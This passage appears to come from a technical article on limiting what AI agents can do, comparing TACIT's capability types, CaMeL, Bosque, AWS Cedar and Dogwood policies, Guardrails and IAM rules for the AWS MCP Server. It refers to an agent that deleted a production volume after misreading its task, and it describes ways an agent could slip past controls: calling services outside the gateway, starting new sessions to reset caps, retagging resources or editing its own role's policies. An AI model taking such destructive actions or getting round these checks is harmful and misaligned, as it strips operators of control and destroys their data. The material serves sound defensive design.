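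In the basic design, the agent's program writes its own permissions. It names the hosts it wants to contact, and the library limits it to those hosts. lampepfl's March README lists no setting that lets an administrator restrict which folders or hosts the program can choose. The later version that Glama reproduces adds administrators' lists for folders, hosts and commands, and an operation must satisfy both the administrator's list and the program's. If the administrator sets no folder list, TACIT confines the agent to the server's working directory, but if there is no host list, the agent can contact any host it names.

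An allowed host is also a broad permission. The later README includes this call as an example:

```
httpRequest("DELETE", "https://api.example.com/item/42")
```

The address is a string, so the call compiles no matter which item it deletes. A program can also attach a classified token to a request without being able to read it, as with Cloudflare's bindings. If an administrator had allowed Railway's host and the agent had been able to use Crane's token this way, the agent could have deleted PocketOS's volume with a program that compiled.

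The compiler's guarantee also ends when a program starts an external command. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands, such as *git diff*, and adding a sandbox where security is critical. None of these checks applies if the agent still has its own shell, so both versions of the README include advice to disable the agent's built-in file, shell and network tools.

### A typed operation can still break a business rule

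In the airline test, the agent can call this function:

```
def cancelReservation(reservationId: String): Reservation
```

The agent receives the airline's policy as text in its prompt. Suppose the policy allows cancellations only for passengers with insurance. A program that cancels an uninsured passenger's booking still compiles, because it passes a string, receives a Reservation and leaks nothing. It would also compile with another customer's reservation number. The Reservation type has an insurance field, but the types don't connect that field to permission to cancel. The printed signature doesn't include a capability either, so here the compiler acts as an ordinary type checker.

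Odersky and colleagues aim to block unauthorised access and leaks. They explicitly don't promise correctness, so an agent may still produce wrong results. MiniMax failed 39% of the airline tasks when writing Scala, though not all of those failures will have involved breaking a rule.

A library programmer could enforce this rule by making *cancelReservation* require a value of a type such as CancellableReservation, which only one trusted function can create after looking up the booking and checking the insurance. As with StagingVolumeId, the type would record the result of a run-time check. The researchers see the library as the natural place for such domain-specific checks but leave them to future work.

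### Secrecy without protection from damage

The main experiment measured whether the agent kept secrets, so an agent that deleted the whole sample project would have counted as secure if it printed no key. AgentDojo includes harmful actions, but it tests whether an outsider can trigger them, not whether an agent misreads its task. None of the experiments involved servers, storage volumes or cloud permissions.

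The later README that Glama reproduces also says that the Classified mechanism "protects confidentiality, not integrity". A program can wrap any text as Classified and write it to a classified file. By default, an agent can therefore overwrite *.ssh/authorized_keys*, which determines who may log in to a machine, without being able to read it. Administrators can turn off such writes with a separate setting.

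### A capability for one staging bucket

The same method could limit what an agent does in the cloud. The following sketch is an illustration, not part of TACIT. An administrator prepares an environment that contains one storage bucket, and the agent writes a program to remove old files from it:

```
// Prepared by the administrator
object Environment {
  val uploads: Bucket = Bucket("staging-uploads")
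}

// Written by the agent
Environment.uploads.list().foreach { file =>
  if (file.ageInDays > 30) file.delete()
}
```

The agent never names a bucket, so it can't confuse staging with production. It also can't turn a string from a log file into a Bucket, as long as the library keeps the constructor private. lampepfl's March instructions for adding a database capability used a class with a public constructor, which might have let agent code create a permission for any database. The later instructions make the constructor private and explain why.

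If the agent called *requestBucket("staging-uploads")* instead, it would supply the bucket name, and the library would have to check that name at run time. The prepared environment doesn't need this check because a person has already chosen the bucket.

The program could still delete every file in the bucket, including ones that a colleague needs. The administrator could provide a Bucket type without a *delete* method, but then the agent couldn't do this task. The type also wouldn't change if someone started keeping production data in the bucket. The library would need an AWS credential, and if it gave access to the whole account, a bug in the library could expose every bucket. The administrator should therefore still restrict the library's role to this bucket.

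### CaMeL tracks the data instead

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. An interpreter carries out the plan. CaMeL labels data while the program runs, whereas TACIT records capabilities in the code's types. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how CaMeL checks each tool call against the origin and context of the data in it.

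A CaMeL-style rule could allow a request to delete a volume if the volume's identifier came from the user, and refuse an otherwise identical request if the identifier came from an email. But in TACIT's published interfaces, an identifier held as a plain String has the same type wherever it came from.

Odersky and colleagues argue that CaMeL loses its labels once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. TACIT avoids this by keeping classified text out of the agent's conversation. They also object to CaMeL's restricted version of Python, in which agents can't define their own functions. They argue that allowing such functions while still providing guarantees before the program runs would require an analysis that takes exponential time in the worst case. Scala's compiler avoids that analysis because each function's type already specifies what the function can use.

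*Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises Python, whose dynamic typing, exceptions and reflection make programs hard to analyse in advance. It recommends a small security language with bounded loops. Odersky and colleagues think a new language takes a lot of effort to introduce, because people have to be able to read it and agents need examples to learn from. They are criticising a competing system, though, and the AgentDojo results don't show a difference in security, since each system let one attack through in 1,926 trials.

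### Bosque: conditions on values and events

Marron (2025), in *Trustworthy-by-Construction Agentic APIs*, proposes interfaces that could express the airline's insurance rule. His proposal builds on Bosque, a programming language designed for automatic checking. The main example is a bank transfer, given here in simplified notation:

```
api transfer(amt: USD, from: Account, payee: Account)
  requires amt > 0
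  requires amt <= env.PAYMENT_LIMIT
    or events.contains(UserApproval(payee, amt))
```

The USD type prevents the agent from passing a number without a currency. The conditions require any transfer above a set limit to have a recorded approval for the same payee and amount. Whoever sets up the agent's environment chooses the limit. The full interface also declares which resources a call needs permission to use, in this case the paying account. Amazon's AgentCore gateway puts similar conditions on arguments in an access policy outside the program.

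Bosque would check these conditions at run time, and where possible before the program starts. The language has no loops, which makes it easier for a mathematical solver to examine every path through a program. In Marron's example, a user asks an agent to pay Tom for half of a lunch. The agent's program uses a model to read the amount from Tom's payment request, then transfers that amount. Tom's request might include a joke instruction to pay him $1,000. Even without information about the joke, the solver could report beforehand that the amount might exceed the limit and that the program never requests approval. TACIT's types don't include such a limit, so its compiler would accept any number as the amount.

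The conditions protect only against problems their author thought of. A payment below the limit can still go to the wrong person without approval. As written, the example also seems to let one approval cover several identical transfers, because the approval stays in the list of events after the first transfer. An agent that retried after a lost connection could pay Tom twice.

The proposal is a research plan with some early results. Marron reports that models such as GPT-4 were roughly 20% more successful at writing code for the Bosque interface than for its TypeScript equivalent. Bosque's existing checker took at most 1.4 seconds to check each of three sample applications of 900 to 1,800 lines. Those applications weren't agent programs, and extending the checker to conditions on events is one of the tasks he proposes.

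## Cedar policies at the AgentCore gateway

AWS sells a service that puts conditions on tool arguments, much as Marron's bank transfer does, but enforces them outside the agent's program. AgentCore is its platform for running agents, and the AgentCore gateway passes their calls to MCP tools. The policy feature became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Administrators write the rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS. AWS generates a Cedar schema from the tools' own schemas, so the policies are type-checked as well as the requests.

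### From a tool call to a decision

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses a tool that pays refunds. Only a user named John may use it, and only for small amounts. With the gateway's identifier shortened, the policy reads:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
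  principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

Suppose John asks his agent to refund a customer $450.

1. The agent sends the gateway the tool's name, the amount and a JSON Web Token, a signed credential from John's login.
2. The gateway verifies the token and builds a Cedar request. The principal is the user named in the token, with details such as the username attached as tags. The action is the tool, the resource is the gateway itself, and the arguments go into a record called *context.input*.
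3. The policy engine evaluates the request. As in AWS's IAM policies, a forbid rule overrides any permit rule, and the engine denies a call that no rule permits.
4. The gateway forwards an allowed call to the tool and returns an error for a denied one.

The username is more trustworthy than the amount. It comes from the signed token, and AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that the model can't invent such a value. The model chooses the amount, so the policy restricts the values it may choose.

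The engine also has a mode that logs its decisions without enforcing them. AWS recommends starting new policies in this mode. Until someone switches to enforcement, a call that the policy would deny still reaches the tool.

### Type-checking the policy

According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, each MCP tool becomes a Cedar action, and each of the tool's inputs becomes a field with a Cedar type:

| Type in the tool's schema | Cedar type | A condition on such a field |
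|---|---|---|
| string | String | `region == "eu-west-1"` |
| integer | Long | `amount < 500` |
| boolean | Bool | `dryRun == true` |
| number | Decimal | `amount.lessThan(decimal("500.0"))` |

The engine accepts only policies that fit this schema. In AWS's *Policy create and update*, an administrator tries to permit an action called *nonExistentTool*, and the engine rejects the policy because no gateway has such an action. AWS's refund example may fail the same way. AWS prints its action name with two underscores in the middle, but AWS's other pages use three, as above. If three is correct, an administrator who copies the example gets an error message instead of a rule that never matches anything.

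According to Cedar's documentation, the validator also catches misspelled fields, comparisons between the wrong types, and policies that read an optional field without checking that it exists. If the refund tool declared its amount as a `number` instead of an `integer`, the condition `amount < 500` would fail validation, because Cedar's `<` doesn't accept decimals.

These checks matter for security because Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation and decides using the others. Ignoring a permit policy only costs the agent a permission, but ignoring a forbid policy can let through a request the administrator wanted to block, if a permit policy allows it. Cedar's developers have proved that a validated policy can't cause most such errors, provided that requests also fit the schema. The exceptions include sums too large for a 64-bit integer.

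The type check has gaps, though. AWS's list of type conversions doesn't mention enumerations, so a field that accepts only "staging" or "production" apparently becomes an ordinary String in Cedar. A rule that forbids deletion when the environment is "prodution" would then pass validation but wouldn't block deletions in production.

### Four refund requests

The refund policy gives these results:

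| User | Amount | Well-typed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | "four hundred" | No | Denied |
| John | 450 | Yes | Allowed |
| John | 600 | Yes | Denied, over the limit |
| Mary | 450 | Yes | Denied, wrong user |

AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends constraining the model's output to the schema, which can stop the malformed request before it reaches Cedar, and checking the arguments again in the tool's code, which can stop it afterward. If the text "four hundred" did reach Cedar, comparing it with 500 would cause an error. Cedar would ignore the policy, and the engine would deny the call because no other policy permits it.

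That result depends on how the administrator wrote the rule. Suppose one policy permits all refunds and another forbids refunds of 500 or more. The malformed amount would then disable the forbid rule, and the engine would allow the call unless something had rejected it earlier. A permit rule that contains the limit is safer, for much the same reason that a Terraform policy should require encryption rather than check for its absence.

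Mary's agent probably wouldn't propose a refund. When an agent requests the list of available tools, the gateway evaluates the policies for that user with the arguments left open, and omits any tool that it would deny whatever the arguments. This mostly saves Mary's agent a failed attempt, since the policy would deny the call anyway. AWS claims that hiding tools eliminates a class of risk, because an agent can't call a tool it doesn't know exists, but an agent can still send a hidden tool's name.

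John's permitted refund could also be a mistake. His agent acts under his identity, so the policy can't distinguish a refund he requested from one triggered by a prompt injection in a customer's email. Cedar also applies the limit to each request separately, so it permits ten refunds of $499, which total $4,990.

### What the agent asserts about a volume

AgentCore's version of Cedar has a limitation that matters for cloud resources. The resource in a request is always the gateway, and policies can't define new kinds of resource. A storage volume therefore appears only as a string among the tool's arguments, and Cedar can't read the volume's tags. A team that wants to protect production might respond by adding a field to its deletion tool:

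```
{
  "name": "delete_volume",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "volumeId": { "type": "string" },
      "environment": { "enum": ["staging", "production"],
                       "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["volumeId", "environment"]
  }
}
```

The team then permits the tool only under this condition:

```
when { context.input.environment == "staging" }
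```

The policy passes validation and looks sensible. Suppose the agent then misreads its task and asks to delete vol-0b22, the volume with the customer records, giving its environment as "staging". The request is well-typed, and Cedar permits it because the policy checks the environment the agent entered, not the volume's actual one. If the tool passes only the identifier on to AWS, AWS deletes the volume and the records on it. If the PocketOS agent's explanation is right, it thought its deletion would affect only staging, so it would have entered the wrong environment here believing it was correct.

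The limit on refunds doesn't have this problem, because the tool pays the amount that Cedar checked. An agent that writes 450 to get past the limit can refund only $450. However, a volume that an agent labels "staging" may still be a production volume. Cedar can safely rely on an argument that determines what the tool will do, but an argument that describes something that already exists needs to be checked against a record.

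One of AWS's example policies forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The policy reads that date from the tool's input, which the agent supplies. If the agent confuses two orders and gives the more recent date, the engine will allow the refund, and only a tool that checks the order itself can catch the error. AWS overlooks this when it writes that the engine will always deny refunds after 90 days.

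### Three ways to look the environment up

The most direct repair is to remove the environment field and let the tool read the volume's tag:

```
def delete_volume(volume_id):
    tags = read_tags(volume_id)
    if tags.get("environment") != "staging":
        raise PermissionError("Not a staging volume")
    ec2.delete_volume(VolumeId=volume_id)
```

This works whatever the agent believes, but it puts the rule in the tool's code, where the security team can't review it alongside the other policies or change it without redeploying the tool.

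A rule that depends on outside data can stay in Cedar if an interceptor supplies the data. An interceptor is a function that the gateway runs before it evaluates the policies, and unlike Cedar, it can query a database or call another service. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) demonstrates this with an insurance company that doesn't want users in the EU to read individual claims. The interceptor determines the user's location and writes it into the tool's arguments as *geography*. A Cedar policy then forbids calls to the two tools that return individual claims if *geography* is "EU".

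An interceptor for the deletion tool would read the volume's tag and write it into the environment field, and it would have to overwrite any value the agent had put there. A policy can presumably refer to the field only if the tool's schema declares it, so the model will see the field and try to fill it in.

AWS's sample code lets users with no recorded location read individual claims. It gives them the location "UNKNOWN", but the location rules forbid only "EU" and "RESTRICTED", and a general permit rule allows the rest. A deletion policy built the same way would let an agent delete any untagged production volume. Permitting deletion only for volumes tagged "staging" avoids this.

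The third option uses Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reported its release in August. One example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lets an agent transfer money only to an account that a lookup tool returned earlier in the session. Here is the same idea applied to volumes, assuming a second tool that describes them:

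```
when temporal {
  formerly within 5m
    AgentCore::Action::"VolumeTool___describe_volume"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      output.volumeId: context.input.volumeId,
      output.environment: "staging"
    }
}
```

The environment now comes from the lookup tool's answer, which the gateway recorded, so the agent can't misstate it. But the answer may be five minutes old, and if a colleague promotes the volume to production in that time, the policy still permits the deletion. A tool that reads the tag immediately before deleting leaves much less time for such a change.

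### Limits across several calls

Dogwood can also cap the total of John's refunds, but the cap is easy to get wrong. InfoQ retells an AWS example in which the limit is $5,000 and an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet. Changing one word, so that the policy adds up requested transfers instead, makes it deny the third.

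The cap also applies only within a session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a new session starts a new count. If the agent can choose the identifier, it can get around the cap by starting a new session. A rule that requires an earlier lookup doesn't have this weakness, because a new session has an empty history, so the agent has to do the lookup again.

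AWS also gives a rule for single-use approvals, which closes the gap in Marron's example. A completed transfer uses up the approval, so the engine denies a repeat. The engine might still allow both of two transfers sent at the same moment, since neither has completed when it evaluates the other.

A policy set that includes temporal conditions can't go through Cedar's automated analysis. AWS says this is why it made Dogwood a separate language.

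### Why software can analyse Cedar policies

Cedar has no loops, and a policy can't change data or call another service. Each policy is therefore a finite condition on the request that software can translate into a logical formula. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, can then answer questions about every possible request at once. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the translation is sound, complete and decidable. This means that the solver's answers match what Cedar would do, and that in principle it can always reach an answer.

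Let P(r) mean that policy P matches request r, and let Old(r) and New(r) mean that the policy set allows r before and after an edit. The examples are from AWS's post on why it chose Cedar:

| Question | What the solver looks for | AWS's example |
|---|---|---|
| Can this rule ever match? | A request where P(r) is true | The customer's tier must be both gold and platinum. No such request exists. |
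| Does it match everything? | A request where P(r) is false | The quantity must be at least 100 or below 100. Again, none exists. |
| Did the edit allow anything new? | A request where New(r) is true and Old(r) is false | An order for 73 units of a limited-edition product |

The third example shows why this is useful. The old policy allowed bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. An edit narrowed the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 units, so the new policy allows discounts on more orders. A reviewer could easily miss this because the edit adds a condition, which makes the policy look stricter.

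The analysis also compares rules with each other. In another of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, and a second forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Because forbid rules override permit rules, the first rule has no effect.

Teams can choose between two validation modes. In strict mode, the engine rejects a new policy if the analysis finds it too permissive, too restrictive or ineffective. In the other mode, the engine runs only the schema check. Teams may choose the weaker mode because some practical designs start with a broad permission. AWS's insurance sample, for example, first permits every authenticated user to call every tool on the gateway, and then adds forbid rules. Strict mode would presumably reject the first rule. That rule also covers tools added later, so if someone connects *delete_volume* to the gateway, every user's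 agent can call it until somebody writes another forbid rule.

### What the analysis can't know

The analysis can't check a policy against the administrator's intent. AWS's written requirement for John's refunds is "$500 or less", but its policy tests for less than 500, so the engine will deny a refund of exactly $500. The policy has the right types, allows some requests and denies others, so neither the validator nor the solver reports a problem. The solver would find the difference if an administrator compared this policy with a version that uses `<=`, but the administrator would first have to suspect a mistake.

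For a similar reason, the solver doesn't flag the misspelled "prodution". The environment is a String that could have any value, including that one, so the forbid rule could match a request and doesn't count as ineffective.

For the deletion tool, the solver can prove that Cedar will never allow a call whose environment field contains "production". But vol-0b22 can still be deleted, because the proof covers only the text in the field, not the volume's actual environment. The solver also doesn't check the tool's code, which might ignore the field or delete something else.

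### Policies drafted from plain English

Administrators can describe a rule in English and have a language model write the Cedar policy. The service validates the draft against the tool schema, runs the analysis and uses any errors to guide a correction. AWS says this loop significantly improves the policies' accuracy, but publishes no figures to support this.

The loop should be good at catching drafts that name a missing tool or can never match. It wouldn't catch a draft that turned "$500 or less" into `< 500`, a mistake that appears in AWS's own documentation, so somebody who knows the intended rule still has to read the Cedar. Cedar is fairly easy to read, and a team can try the draft in logging mode before enforcing it.

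AWS has since extended the feature to Dogwood, as it describes in *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. Cedar's analysis doesn't support temporal conditions, so an administrator should probably read the Dogwood drafts more carefully.

### Guardrail scores

In June 2026, AWS added Bedrock Guardrails to the policy feature (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, AWS, 2026). Guardrails are classifiers that check for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive information. Each returns a score from 0 to 1, which a policy compares with a threshold.

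Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, tested a rule that blocks a request if its violence score exceeds 0.2, the default. The rule let "hello" through and blocked an English threat. In a test of calls to a language model, it blocked the same Japanese threat three times out of four. Four attempts are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that identical requests can get different decisions. Cedar's ordinary conditions don't behave like this, and AWS advertises the feature as deterministic.

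Guardrails could stop an agent from passing injected instructions on to another tool. They wouldn't block the volume's deletion, because the ID "vol-0b22" contains nothing violent, private or manipulative. Policies can also suppress a tool's output if it contains, for example, an email address. The engine checks the output after the tool has finished, so suppressing it can keep data from the agent but can't undo a deletion.

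Jinno also found that the engine rejected requests when it couldn't obtain a score. A single rule covering models on both Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure caused it to reject every request to Azure, including harmless ones. Separate rules for the two models solved the problem. Rejecting harmless requests is inconvenient, but safer than Cedar's usual practice of ignoring a rule that causes an error.

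### Calls that don't pass through the gateway

AWS describes the policy layer as a checkpoint the model can't circumvent, but it enforces policies only on traffic that goes through the gateway. The PocketOS agent's curl request would have bypassed the gateway and any Cedar policy there. AWS documents how to make the gateway the only route to agents and tools hosted on AgentCore's own runtime. For an outside service such as Railway, the team has to keep every working credential other than the gateway's out of the agent's reach.

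Cedar can also run inside the agent's software. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes a library that evaluates a policy before each tool call and denies every call if it can't identify the user. This needs no gateway, but the check is then part of the program it is supposed to restrict.

Even when a call passes through the gateway, Cedar can check only its arguments. Cloudflare's *execute* tool takes a single argument, a string of code. Cedar can search a string for a pattern with wildcards but, as AWS notes, doesn't support regular expressions. A rule against code containing "DELETE" would stop the DNS program from the Cloudflare example, but it would miss a program that joined "DEL" and "ETE" while running.

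AWS's insurance sample includes a tool of this kind, *text_to_sql*, and doesn't rely on Cedar to check the queries. The interceptor exchanges the user's login for a temporary credential with that user's permissions. Lake Formation, another AWS service, then filters the rows and columns when the query runs. If a policyholder's agent queries every claim in the database, it gets back only that policyholder's claims.

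## AWS's MCP server: limiting agents through cloud permissions

In AWS's insurance sample, the service that holds the data checks each query against the user's own permissions. The AWS MCP Server applies the same approach to nearly all of AWS. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor can use it to call AWS services with the permissions of the user or role that connected them. AWS (2026) announced the server's general availability on 6 May 2026, after a preview that began in late 2025.

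The server grants no permissions. By default, an agent can use it to do anything its user or role could already do. But AWS marks the requests that pass through the server, so administrators can write stricter rules for them.

### One tool for the whole API

The server's general tool, *call_aws*, covers most of AWS's more than 15,000 API operations, according to AWS's *Understanding the MCP Server tools*. It checks each call's syntax, so an agent that misspells a parameter gets an error. As before, any string passes as a volume's identifier.

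A second tool, *run_script*, takes a Python program written by the agent and runs it in a sandbox on AWS's side. One program can list volumes, look up their properties and delete the ones it selects. AWS limits each account to three requests per second to the server. But a script presumably counts as one request however many API calls it makes, so the limit would hardly slow down a script that deletes resources.

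The sandbox, which AWS presents as a way to let agents process data safely, has no network access and can't reach the developer's files or shell, but it inherits the user's AWS permissions. A script allowed to read customer records and write to any storage bucket could therefore copy the records to a bucket in a stranger's account. AWS recommends additional rules, which it calls a data perimeter, that allow access only to trusted resources and only from expected networks.

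AWS's *Agent Toolkit for AWS* user guide (2026) describes the path of a request. For the deletion of a volume, it looks like this:

1. The agent passes a DeleteVolume call to *call_aws*.
2. A small proxy program on the developer's machine signs the request with the developer's AWS credentials.
3. The server verifies the signature, adds two marks to the request context and forwards the request to EC2, the AWS service that manages servers and their volumes.
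4. EC2 evaluates the policies, then deletes the volume or returns an error.

### The two marks

The marks are context keys, named values that a policy can test. The first, `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, is true for any request that comes through one of AWS's managed MCP servers. The second, `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`, identifies the server. Its value is "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com" for the general server and "eks-mcp.amazonaws.com" for the one that manages Kubernetes clusters through Amazon's EKS service.

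AWS adds the keys after the request has left the developer's machine, so the agent can't change them, and they are better evidence than the client name in an MCP request. AWS doesn't add them for MCP servers that customers run themselves. Such a server can attach its own tags when it requests temporary credentials, and policies can check those tags, but the administrator has to trust that nobody has modified the server's code.

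A request that doesn't come through a managed server lacks both keys. When a key is missing, a condition that requires it to equal some value fails, but a condition that requires it to differ from that value succeeds, which makes policies easy to get wrong. *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers*, which announced the keys in March 2026, includes a statement that denies all EKS operations if `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` differs from "eks-mcp.amazonaws.com". AWS presumably meant to block only other MCP servers, since it labeled the statement "DenyEKSOperationsViaOtherMCP". But the statement also blocks developers working from the command line, because their requests lack the key. The version in AWS's *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol* avoids this problem by also requiring `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` to be true.

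### How the permission layers combine

AWS has several layers of policy, and a request has to get through every layer that applies to it. Suppose an agent's role is subject to these four:

| Layer | What it covers | Who usually sets it | What it allows in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | One user or role | The team that owns the role | Listing, creating, tagging and deleting volumes |
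| Permissions boundary | One user or role | The security team | Listing, creating and deleting volumes |
| Session policy | One temporary session of a role | The program that requests the session | Listing and deleting volumes |
| Service control policy (SCP) | Some or all of an organization's accounts | A central governance team | Everything, but only in European regions |

The agent can list and delete volumes in European regions. It can't tag them, because the boundary leaves out tagging, and it can't create them, because the session policy leaves out creation. Only the identity policy grants permissions, and the other three limit which of those the agent can use.

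Let I, B, S and O be the sets of requests that the identity policies, the boundary, the session policy and the SCPs allow, and let D be the set that any of them explicitly denies. Leaving aside policies attached to the resource itself, the agent's permissions are

(I ∩ B ∩ S ∩ O) \ D

A layer that nobody has configured drops out of the intersection.

The layers help most when somebody makes a mistake in one of them. AWS observes that coding agents tend to write IAM policies that are far broader than necessary. If a developer accepts an agent's draft that lets this role perform every EC2 operation, the agent still can't tag volumes.

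The SCP in the example guards against using the wrong region, which is an easy mistake to make through this server. According to AWS's user guide, operations run in Virginia unless the user configures a different default region or names one in the request. If an agent leaves the region out, a company that must keep its data in Europe could end up with a volume in the United States. An SCP can check the key `aws:RequestedRegion` and deny the request, whichever tool or role it comes from. SCPs also restrict the root users of an organization's member accounts, but they don't apply to its management account.

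Session policies are the most precise layer, because a program can request a new session for every tool call. For example, it can attach AWS's ready-made ReadOnlyAccess policy when the agent uses a tool that only lists volumes, even if the role allows deleting them. Companies that write their own agents can do this. People who use Claude Code or Cursor can choose the role in a configuration file, but can't make the product request a narrower session for each call, so they depend more on the boundary and the SCPs.

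A session policy also has to come from code that the model doesn't control. If the agent can read the role's original credentials, it can use those instead of the session's more restricted ones.

### A policy for staging volumes

Here is a complete identity policy for an agent's role that developers sometimes use as well:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ListVolumes",
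      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ec2:DescribeVolumes",
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "DeleteStagingVolumes",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "ec2:DeleteVolume",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:111122223333:volume/*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringEquals": { "aws:ResourceTag/environment": "staging" }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NoDeletionThroughMCP",
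      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "ec2:Delete*",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The policy allows deletion in one statement and denies it in the next so that an agent can review the volumes through the MCP server and suggest which ones to delete, while a person or a reviewed script deletes them.

Assume that no other policies apply, that vol-0a11 is tagged as staging and vol-0b22 as production, and that neither is attached to a server. All four of these requests are well-typed:

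| Request | Sender | `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete vol-0a11 | Agent, through the MCP server | true | Denied by *NoDeletionThroughMCP* |
| Delete vol-0b22 | Agent, through the MCP server | true | Denied by *NoDeletionThroughMCP* |
| Delete vol-0a11 | Person, from the command line | missing | Allowed by *DeleteStagingVolumes* |
| Delete vol-0b22 | Cleanup script, through AWS's Python library | missing | Denied, because no statement allows it |

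The agent and the person both ask to delete vol-0a11 using the same role. IAM has no test for whether the sender is human. Even `aws:PrincipalArn`, the key that identifies the principal, contains the role's name, not the name of whoever is using it (AWS). The person's request succeeds only because it lacks the mark.

The script's request to delete vol-0b22 fails because the role lacks permission, while the agent's fails because of an explicit denial. If an administrator later gave the role a broader permission, the script's request would succeed, but the denial would still block the agent's.

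The marks cover requests made through AWS's managed MCP servers, but not everything an agent triggers. A limit meant to apply to everything the role does therefore belongs in a rule that doesn't depend on the marks, such as the tag condition or a permissions boundary.

### What if the agent can change the tags?

The tag condition checks the tag in AWS's own record of the volume. Unlike in the Cedar example, the request has no field where the agent could write "staging".

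AWS has another key with a similar name, `aws:RequestTag`, which contains the tags the caller is asking AWS to attach. If an administrator used it in *DeleteStagingVolumes* by mistake, the permission would never apply, because a deletion request attaches no tags. `aws:RequestTag` is the right key for creating volumes. A new volume has no tags yet, and AWS records the ones in the request, so a rule that new volumes must have the tag "staging" is as reliable as the limit on refunds.

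AWS lets policy authors add *IfExists* to a condition operator, which makes the condition succeed when the key is missing. With *StringEqualsIfExists*, the role could delete every untagged volume, including any used in production.

The tag is a weaker safeguard if the agent can edit it. The policy above doesn't allow tagging, but agents that set up infrastructure often need to tag things. If an administrator adds that permission, this statement stops the agent from retagging vol-0b22:

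```
{
  "Sid": "ProtectEnvironmentTag",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "ec2:CreateTags",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "ForAnyValue:StringEquals": { "aws:TagKeys": "environment" }
  }
}
```

`aws:TagKeys` lists the names of the tags in a request, and `ForAnyValue` makes the condition apply if any of them is "environment". The agent can still add other tags, such as a project name. However, EC2 also checks the tagging permission when a caller tags a volume while creating it, so somebody else has to put the environment tag on the agent's new volumes.

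The statement doesn't need to cover removing tags, because the role can't delete a volume that has no environment tag. If the policy had instead let the role delete every volume except those tagged as production, an agent could have removed the tag from vol-0b22 and then deleted the volume.

Permission to edit policies is more dangerous than permission to edit tags, because an agent that can rewrite its role's identity policy can remove the condition. A permissions boundary limits what the agent can gain, as long as the role can't change the boundary.

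### Denials that no longer deny anything

During the preview, the AWS MCP Server had three permissions of its own, named *aws-mcp:InvokeMcp*, *aws-mcp:CallReadOnlyTool* and *aws-mcp:CallReadWriteTool*. A company that wanted its agents to read but not change anything could have used this statement:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "aws-mcp:CallReadWriteTool",
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

AWS then stopped using these permissions, and statements that refer to them now have no effect. AWS's *Troubleshooting AWS MCP Server identity and access* has an entry for administrators whose denials no longer block access. The statement above is unchanged and still syntactically valid, but it no longer stops an agent whose role can delete volumes from deleting them through the server.

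The change also affected companies that had no *aws-mcp* statements. During the preview, a role needed permission to use the server, but now any role can use it. This doesn't let anyone do more than they could already do from the command line, but an administrator who had never granted access to the server may not realize that agents can use it.

In its March post, AWS presented the change as a simplification that would spare customers from maintaining separate permissions. The post didn't mention existing denials, though the user guide tells customers to replace them. A validator like Cedar's, which rejects policies that name a nonexistent tool, would catch the statement if someone wrote it today. The statement would have passed during the preview, when the permission existed, so the company would have needed to recheck its old policies after the change.

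AWS's suggested replacement denies everything that comes through a managed MCP server, which is stricter than the old denial of *CallReadWriteTool* alone. A company that still wants its agents to read can make exceptions:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "NotAction": [
    "ec2:Describe*",
    "s3:GetObject",
    "s3:ListBucket"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
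  }
}
```

*NotAction* means every action except those listed, so it also covers destructive operations whose names don't begin with "Delete". For example, EC2's *TerminateInstances* permanently removes a server and, by default, deletes its system disk. On a role with broader permissions, denying `ec2:Delete*` would not block it.

An administrator can find a rule that no longer has any effect by sending a request that the rule should block. DeleteVolume's DryRun parameter makes this test safe. With the staging policy in force, a dry run on vol-0a11 should fail through the MCP server and succeed from the command line. Reading the logs is less reliable, because AWS's *Logging AWS MCP Server API calls using AWS CloudTrail* still gives *CallReadWriteTool* as an example of a logged action, which could easily lead an administrator to conclude that the permission still exists.

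### A separate role for the agent

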